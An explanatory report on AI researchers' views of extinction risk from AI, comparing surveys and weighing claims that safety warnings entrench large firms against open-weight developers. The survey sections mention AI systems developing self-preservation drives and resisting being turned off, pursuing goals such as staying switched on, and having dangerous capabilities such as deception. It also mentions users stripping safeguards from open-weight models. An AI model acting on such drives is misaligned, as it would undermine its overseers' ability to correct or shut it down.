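# Do AI researchers think AI safety is overhyped, and does safety talk protect large firms from open-source rivals?

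## The two claims and the terms they use

AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It covers ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but most of the public argument concerns existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Researchers, company heads and politicians disagree widely about the size of that risk. They also disagree about why the companies that build the most capable systems talk about it so much.

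People who distrust warnings about AI tend to make two claims, often together. The overstatement claim is that those who warn of catastrophe exaggerate the danger. The entrenchment claim is that their warnings protect large AI companies, because frightened governments write rules that start-ups can't afford to follow but large companies can, or rules that stop developers from giving their models away. The usual term for this is regulatory capture, which means regulation that an industry, or some of its firms, obtains or steers for its own benefit. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made both claims in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, calling fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" and accusing large companies of encouraging them.

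### A short chronology

- On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a statement of a single sentence. It called for the world to treat the reduction of extinction risk from AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.
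- The same day, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) relayed one writer's suspicion of a link between the campaign and AI executives' calls for regulation.
- In autumn 2023 Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused large AI companies of stoking fear for their own benefit, as Business Insider (2023) reported.
- In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
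- On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, which a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, endorsed. Many people read Hubinger's post as a gaffe or as marketing before a share sale, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.
- Days later Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman and Elon Musk agreed, and President Trump rejected the idea, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*.

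### Why neither claim settles the other

The size of a danger does not depend on who profits from talk of it. Large firms may benefit from fear of AI even if the danger is real, and people may exaggerate the danger without any encouragement from those firms. A person can therefore accept both claims, either one alone, or neither, and each of these four positions has defenders.

Ng and LeCun think the danger is exaggerated and the companies are self-serving. Others, including Adam Kinzinger and Daniel Kokotajlo, think the danger is real but still distrust the companies. Kinzinger, a former US congressman, takes Coxon's warning seriously in *AI Could Be Dangerous. I Am Just As Wary Of The Tech CEOs*, then describes what the chief executives have at stake in the rules they propose. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over concerns like Coxon's, said the companies' talk is a way to "dissipate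 and redirect" political will, in an Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. He accuses companies of using safety talk to head off effective action, whereas Ng accuses them of using it to get burdensome rules passed.

The blogger Scott Alexander takes the danger seriously too, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* calls every version of the corporate-plot story "clearly false". People can also doubt the danger without attributing the warnings to business motives. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of numerical forecasts of doom, yet complains that talk of "corporate conspiracies" has crowded out careful analysis of the risk. Ng's Senate statement explains how honest people could get the risk wrong without any financial motive. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Ng argues that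 people overestimate unlikely disasters when they can picture them vividly, and he includes some AI scientists among those people. More recently, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) said he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but still accused big AI companies of using talk of danger to block open-source rivals.

People also fall between these positions. GZERO Media's article attributes the executives' warnings to both legitimate concern and financial self-interest, and most human motives are probably mixed in this way. Warnings from people with nothing to gain can also help people who do stand to gain. The Decoder reported LeCun's complaint that warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell give corporate lobbyists ammunition.

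LeCun's complaint shows that the entrenchment claim is partly about motive and partly about effect. A law could put small developers out of business even if everyone who asked for it was sincere, and a company could lobby for purely cynical reasons and gain nothing. Evidence of motive, such as what executives believe, therefore has to be kept separate from evidence of a law's effect on competition, such as the cost of complying with it.

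Motive still matters, because a warning from a company that stands to profit from it deserves less weight than the same warning from someone with no stake. But discounting the warning doesn't affect the other reasons for or against believing in the danger. In *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of a newsletter on AI, argues that Amodei's policy proposals are too timid for the danger Amodei describes. Hashim thinks this mismatch makes it easy to see Amodei as one more chief executive seeking favourable regulation, but adds that seeing him that way could be a fatal mistake if he is right about the future.

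### What "overhyped" can mean

In the overstatement claim, "overhyped" has at least three meanings, and a researcher can agree with one and reject the others.

Calling AI safety overhyped can mean that the probability of catastrophe is exaggerated. Ng means this when he calls the risk of an AI takeover that ends in extinction "vanishingly small". In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that progress in AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put nearly the same question to the audience of a lecture at Harvard, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Answers to the two questions are therefore not directly comparable. Someone who expects governments to step in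 before things go badly wrong could consistently answer 2% to the original question and 40% to the modified one.

It can also mean that the risk takes up too much attention compared with harms that AI already causes. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that discussion had returned to existential risk while other dangers received lower priority, including military systems that already help to kill people. LeCun made a similar complaint, citing the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). This complaint is about how limited time, money and political interest are divided, and a person can make it while accepting that the risk of extinction is well above zero.

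Questions about priorities bear on the complaint about attention, but they measure something different from questions about probability. Kestin and Soares asked their audience both kinds. Before the event, 93% of the 89 people whose answers they could match agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about a global priority, but only 57% put the probability of catastrophe at 40% or higher. At least 36% of the group therefore agreed with the sentence while giving a probability below 40%. They had all chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares, who co-wrote the book, so the percentages are weak evidence about anyone else's views. The gap still shows that people can consider a risk a priority without thinking it likely, since a small chance of a very large loss can seem worth a great deal of effort.

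Even the priority question doesn't cover all of Shoker's point. The sentence compares extinction with pandemics and nuclear war but leaves out the other harms of AI, so a signatory might well think surveillance or autonomous weapons deserve even more attention. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for work on both immediate risks such as misinformation and the threat to human existence. A survey can test the complaint properly only if respondents have to compare one AI harm with another, or say whether a given kind of research should get more effort than it does now.

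Finally, "overhyped" can mean that the technology itself is oversold. A writer for the LPE Project thinks the danger is a speculative bubble and wants policymakers to resist the industry's promises. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* similarly argues that boosters and doomers both proclaim the technology's awesome power. On this view, a warning of extinction works as advertising for AI. The survey questions relevant to this meaning are about when researchers expect AI to manage particular tasks, or whether they think current methods can produce human-level systems.

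A strong version of this view has become hard to hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts guided, found that AI capabilities were improving faster than many experts had expected; in 2025 several systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. There could still be a bubble, since investors can overpay for a technology that works. People can also believe in the technology without fearing extinction. Ng, for example, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and thinks the talk of catastrophe is overblown.

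The term "AI safety" is also ambiguous. The international report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects, according to a summary by IISD, a research institute. Loss of control is one of the malfunctions, and the report also lists cyberattacks, unreliable systems and disruption of the labour market. A researcher who thinks extinction is far-fetched could still spend a career on these other risks. Ng, for example, wants regulation to make medical devices and self-driving cars safe. A headline that researchers find "AI safety" overhyped, or that they support it, is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the question they were asked.

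### Frontier, closed and open-weight models

The entrenchment claim has its own terms, mostly about who can get access to a model. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the developer is usually a large company.

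The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, such as a chat application or a connection that lets other companies' software send requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further for their own purposes, without giving them the weights.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines and keep patients' data in the building, and a small company can adapt it to a minority language without paying to train one from scratch. But a malicious user can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor the model's use or recall it after release. This is why safety arguments and competition arguments conflict over open-weight models in particular. The international report,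 published in February 2026, put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, which is close enough for the open models to be serious competition.

Large firms also release open-weight models. Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, released Llama, and Alibaba released Qwen. OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, has released open-weight ones too. Favouring large firms over small ones is therefore a different effect from favouring closed developers over open ones. An expensive test before every release might bankrupt a start-up but barely affect Meta, whereas neither could comply with a duty to monitor every user if it gave its weights away.

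Most people in the dispute say "open source" where "open-weight" would be more exact. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone can read, change and share the code, with few conditions. Most developers of downloadable models publish the weights but withhold the training code and data. Gizmodo reported that Meta advertises Llama as open source because developers can use it free of charge under Meta's licence, but that licence restricts what they may do with it.

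The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the long-standing definition of open-source software, has written a stricter test for AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and all the training data they can legally share, with a detailed description of the rest. When volunteers tried the definition out, Pythia and OLMo, two models from non-profit groups, passed. Llama 2, Grok, and models from Microsoft and the French company Mistral failed. Some critics want the definition to require all the training data. The Initiative answers that this would make open-source AI impossible in fields like medicine, where developers often cannot legally share the data.

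The dispute over what counts as "open source" matters because governments have to decide whether downloadable models should face extra testing or be exempt from reporting duties. An exemption for "open source" models would cover Llama 2 under Meta's use of the term but not under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

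## Surveys that ask researchers how likely a catastrophe is

Several groups have asked AI researchers how likely an AI catastrophe is. If fears of catastrophe are exaggerated, one might expect answers close to zero. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The median answer was usually 5% in the first three rounds and 10% in the fourth. How informative these figures are depends on who answered and the exact question they were asked.

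### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published AI research to take its surveys, whether or not they know anything about risk. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and invited everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people.

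The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the method, Grace explains that the vague description was meant to avoid giving people who worry about extinction a special reason to accept, and the payment to encourage everybody else.

Nobody sees the whole questionnaire. Software sends each respondent at random to some of the questions, and to one of several wordings of the same question, so that AI Impacts can check how much the wording matters. The question about extinction has three versions:

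- The basic version asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.
- The loss-of-control version asks about the same outcome, but only where the cause is human inability to control advanced AI systems.
- The hundred-year version repeats the basic one and adds a time limit of 100 years.

AI Impacts also asks every respondent about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must assume that someone will eventually build it, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

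According to AI Impacts, at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each type of question. Some readers mistakenly concluded that few researchers had answered anything about extinction, because only about a quarter of respondents were randomly assigned the hundred-year version in 2023.

### Results from 2016 to 2023

The 2016 round had 352 respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, reports a median probability of 5% for extremely bad outcomes and 20% for extremely good ones. By 2022 the median for extremely good outcomes had fallen to 10%, while the median for extremely bad outcomes was still 5%.

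The 2023 round was much bigger, with 2,778 respondents, and its results are the most quoted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a median of 5% on the basic question, with 47% of those who answered it giving a probability of at least 10%. The loss-of-control version had a median of 10%, with 51% of answers at 10% or above. The medians were both 5% for the hundred-year version and for extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence, with 41% and 38% of answers, respectively, at 10% or above. These results are commonly summarized as showing that between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction.

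These numbers are odd. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by advances in AI, so the loss-of-control version can't warrant a higher answer than the basic one. Software assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. Part of the explanation is probably that people answer in round numbers. If hardly anyone writes 7% or 8%, the median stays at 5% until about half the answers are 10% or higher, and then it jumps to 10%. An increase in that share from 47% to 51% is enough to double the median.

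These researchers commonly gave disaster some probability, even when they expected things to go well. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Of the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

Grace and her co-authors also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, which is close to asking whether the danger is overhyped. About 11% answered "almost entirely" and another 44% "to a large extent", a small majority in total. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had the general public in mind. That would make the answer compatible with the 5% median, because a researcher can think that most people's fears are mistaken and still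 see a real chance of disaster.

Another set of questions began with Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

### The round of December 2024

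*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of AI Impacts' fourth survey, which ran in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. AI Impacts describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents to its survey a year earlier. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses (10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 to analyze.

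The median answer to the basic question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The three versions of the question together drew 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18.2%; 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The Czech technology site smartmania.cz reports the same median and a mean of 18%.

The median doubled in fourteen months, but opinion changed only slightly. Weighted by the number of answers, about 47% of responses to the three versions in 2023 were at 10% or above, compared with 51% in 2024. The median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few answers change. The mean doesn't jump in this way, and on the basic question it rose only from the 16.2% that Kestin and Soares cite for 2023 to 18.3%. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so a change in who answered could account for some of the difference.

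The mean lies well above the median because nobody can answer less than 0%, while a few people answer 50% or more. Suppose that eleven researchers give probabilities of extinction of 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 50 and 75%. The median is the sixth answer, 10%. The answers add up to 199, so the mean is about 18%, and the two highest answers account for 125 of those points. If the 75% answer were 20% instead, the mean would drop to about 13% and the median would still be 10%. The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean depends more on how worried the most worried are. It would be misleading to report either figure as what "researchers believe", since in this example only two of the eleven answered 10% and nobody answered 18%.

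Support for safety research has grown more steadily than estimates of the danger. AI Impacts asks researchers how much society should prioritise research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, relative to today. The share who wanted more of it was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, in which 68% wanted AI safety to have more priority. Both surveys defined safety broadly, though. The 2021 paper's definition included making systems more robust and more trustworthy, which a researcher could support without considering extinction.

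Researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In 2023, 39% chose faster and 35% slower. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% between the two years. Many people who want more safety research therefore do not want AI to slow down.

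These answers were more than eighteen months old when they were published, and they predate the public warnings and resignations of 2026. They probably also give too little weight to researchers at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The news site Cybernews ran a more recent but far smaller poll of 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% said it was not plausible at all. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what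 is probably the same poll, and reports that more than half would slow or stop development. It would be rash to infer a trend from so few respondents, especially with no indication of how Cybernews chose them.

### Other surveys, other catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years.

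Panel members answered separately for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of the catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For the period to 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some of them expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

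To combine the 2% and the 10% into one overall probability, we would need to know how likely each scenario is, and how likely something in between is. In an earlier wave of the panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that the rapid scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. This figure is a forecast of how colleagues will vote, but it is easy to mistake for the probability of the rapid scenario. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to pick that scenario may be almost certain that most of the panel will pick another. The institute originally presented the figure as a probability, and changed the wording after readers objected.

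Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which panel members answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds they see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and they can change their answers. This is meant to clear up disagreements that come only from misunderstanding and to stop people deferring to the most senior members. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, from false information to weapons, over three rounds.

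The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures. The highest probability among the risks they rated most severe was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical countermeasures in place, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

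Those percentages are less alarming than they look beside the others, because the study defines catastrophe broadly. Examples include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count. Saeri and colleagues admit that these thresholds may not be equally serious, and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added up.

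The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a "major harm event", which it defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Its median expert gave that a 62% chance by the end of 2050. A loss of just over $100 billion therefore counts as a "catastrophe" in one survey and a much lesser event in this one.

| Survey | What has to happen | By when | Assumption | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
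| AI Impacts, December 2024, in Portfolio's account | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | None | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress to 2030 | Median 2% or 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | None | Median 62% |
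| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Late 2030 | No new countermeasures | Mean 21.5% |

One researcher could give all of these answers without contradiction. The definitions can't even be ranked from mild to severe. If AI systems took permanent control and left everyone alive, that would count for AI Impacts but not as a catastrophe under the institute's definition. The reverse is true of an engineered plague that killed a billion people, after which the rest of the world recovered. The AI Impacts respondents' figure of 10% therefore doesn't show that they are more worried than the institute's panel, at 2%, or less worried than the Delphi experts, at 21.5%.

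Surveys with almost the same wording can also produce different results. A separate 2019 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the conferences AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022, offered the same five outcomes as the AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues report that its 524 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%, while AI Impacts found 5% in every round up to 2023. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, in which 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

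### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. Dietterich thought many of the questions came from the point of view of people who already feared extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the framing of the extinction question, and discussed the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both have a strong interest in such risks, paid for the survey.

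One fair criticism is that the question about high-level machine intelligence makes respondents assume that someone will build it, which plenty of researchers doubt. But the basic extinction question doesn't include that assumption, and its median answer in 2023 was the same. Respondents could enter zero, and they could put all their probability on extremely good outcomes. Half of them answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. On funding, AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

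The reply can't rule out that naming extinction puts the idea in people's heads. An open question avoids the problem, though the University College London survey that used one had a response rate of only 4%. Grace also concedes that nobody knows what respondents picture when they read "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Respondents' written comments suggest that many have something other than literal extinction in mind, so a headline such as "researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" overstates what they said.

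The most serious doubt is whether the people who answered are representative. In 2023, 85% of the people invited didn't answer, and in 2024 about 90% didn't. AI Impacts points out that surveys with very large invitation lists usually get response rates of around 10%, but a sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the median estimates would be too high.

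Grace can almost rule out one form of this bias. About 95% of the people who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, so very few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Even if the 5% who left were the least worried of all, and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the question, the median would still be 5%. This calculation can't rule out bias from people who never started the survey. If all of them thought the risk was zero, the median for everyone invited would be zero.

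So the case has to rest on indirect evidence. AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents and found that women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Their lower response rate would raise the survey's estimates of extreme outcomes, but only slightly, because women were only about a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate would reduce the survey's estimates of those risks. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they feared the consequences of such research, for instance that it would help campaigns to slow AI down.

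Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines put the median chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5%, the same as respondents overall. At most, they remembered the subject coming up in conversation a few times, so fear of AI is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. This is the best evidence that committed worriers did not produce the overall median.

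That is a good answer to the charge of bias, but if people who have barely considered the question give the same number as the whole group, the number can hardly come from expert study. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, which suggests that the worry doesn't go away with more thought, though it could also mean that worried people are more likely to keep thinking about it. Severin Field has since surveyed AI experts on how well they know the arguments about safety.

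Non-response also matters less for some uses of the survey than for others. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace's summary of the 2023 round, argued that comparisons between questions can be accurate even where the absolute levels are wrong. If the same unrepresentative people expect AI to master one task long before another, they may well be right about the order.

People may also write "5%" when they mean "almost never". In a study by Ezra Karger and others, college graduates first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way.

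AI Impacts reasonably replies that someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to use a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 25% or more, and they can't all have meant a tiny probability. Grace adds that, as far as she knows, only one study has found an effect of this size, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are better. Still, a million-fold difference from a change of format is a reason not to treat anyone's small probability as a measurement.

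The survey's results suggest that some respondents probably write down a 10% chance of extinction without feeling what it implies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI Impacts Survey*, thought the 2023 answers contradicted one another, because anyone who really saw a 10% chance of human extinction ought to be extremely concerned about it. The 2024 results have the same tension. While 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, only 46% thought that very powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. For an AI that causes a catastrophe, the figure was 43%, and for false information such as deepfakes it was 83%. The comparison is imperfect, because the questions about concern cover only the next thirty years.

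Finally, knowing how to build AI doesn't make anyone good at predicting its effects, and there is direct evidence that these researchers are poor forecasters. In 2023 their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than humans by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. The forecast for all tasks was 17 years away when AI Impacts asked for the year in which a given probability would be reached, but 34 years away when it asked for the probability by a given year. Superforecasters, who forecast by trade, are also less worried. In a 2022 exercise that Karger ran, they gave a median probability of 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts.

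Grace accepts most of this. In the *FAQ* she calls the forecasts rough estimates and says they are mainly useful for disproving the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. They do disprove it, but they can't establish whether the true probability is 10% or 0.1%. A researcher who thinks the danger is overstated could accept every number in the surveys and still say that the respondents are guessing.

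Poor forecasting could also have made respondents too optimistic about the risk, because they may have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Each new group of respondents gave an earlier date for machines that can do every task, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought a global catastrophe was about five times as likely if progress is rapid.

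## Researchers who say the risk is overstated, and their reasons

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked AI experts directly whether the risks are exaggerated, while researchers in the AI Impacts surveys were mainly asked how likely a catastrophe is. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe.) In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them.

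### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field ran the survey during a summer fellowship in Cambridge, probably in 2024, and emailed it to 1,090 people. Most had published at the NeurIPS conference. About 100 were doctoral students in machine learning, roughly 20 were LinkedIn connections, and some were safety researchers from the fellowship. Field received 111 responses (about 10%). The term "experts" overstates the experience of some respondents, since a year's work in machine learning was enough to qualify.

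Field used the language model Claude to extract objections to safety arguments from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had held with AI researchers. Field then turned the top nine objections into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements refer to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

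| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Industry, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
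| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

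Safety researchers and other groups disagreed most about whether the risks are overstated. Academics and industry staff leaned slightly toward agreeing that they are, while safety researchers firmly disagreed.

The safety researchers' averages deserve little weight, though. These researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people at most, and there were probably seven, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1 on the "overstated" statement, the group's mean would have been 2.14 instead of 1.57. Most of them also came from the fellowship that funded the study. People who have made a career of AI safety are unlikely to think the danger is exaggerated, so their answers mainly reflect who goes into the field.

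If the same people rated both statements, at least nearly half of the 43% who called the risks overstated, and possibly all of them, also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, only 23% did not. Even if everyone in that 23% also called the risks overstated, another 20% of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The overlap could be as high as 43%.

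A researcher can call the risk overstated and still worry about it, because "overstated" compares the risk with what other people say about it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A researcher whose own figure is 1% could fairly call that a tenfold exaggeration and still find 1% alarming. Some people who warn about AI also criticise other people's warnings. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, sets out the dangers of powerful AI at length, but also criticises "doomerism" and says that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024.

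The 43% is therefore a poor estimate of how many researchers dismiss the danger. The 23% who did not agree that researchers should be concerned is a better estimate, though some of them were presumably neutral.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field found that people who called the risks overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. They generally wanted AGI sooner, too. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" view. People with the opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but that division may be too neat. Some correlations between the beliefs are as low as 0.25, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so plenty of people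 must hold a mixture of the two.

People with the "tool" view also knew less about AI safety research. Field asked respondents how well they knew several safety terms, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

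Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But the causation could easily run the other way, with people who find the arguments convincing going on to read about them and learn the vocabulary. The same could be true of the AI Impacts respondents who had thought most about the subject. People who know many astrological terms are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was also weak, at -0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

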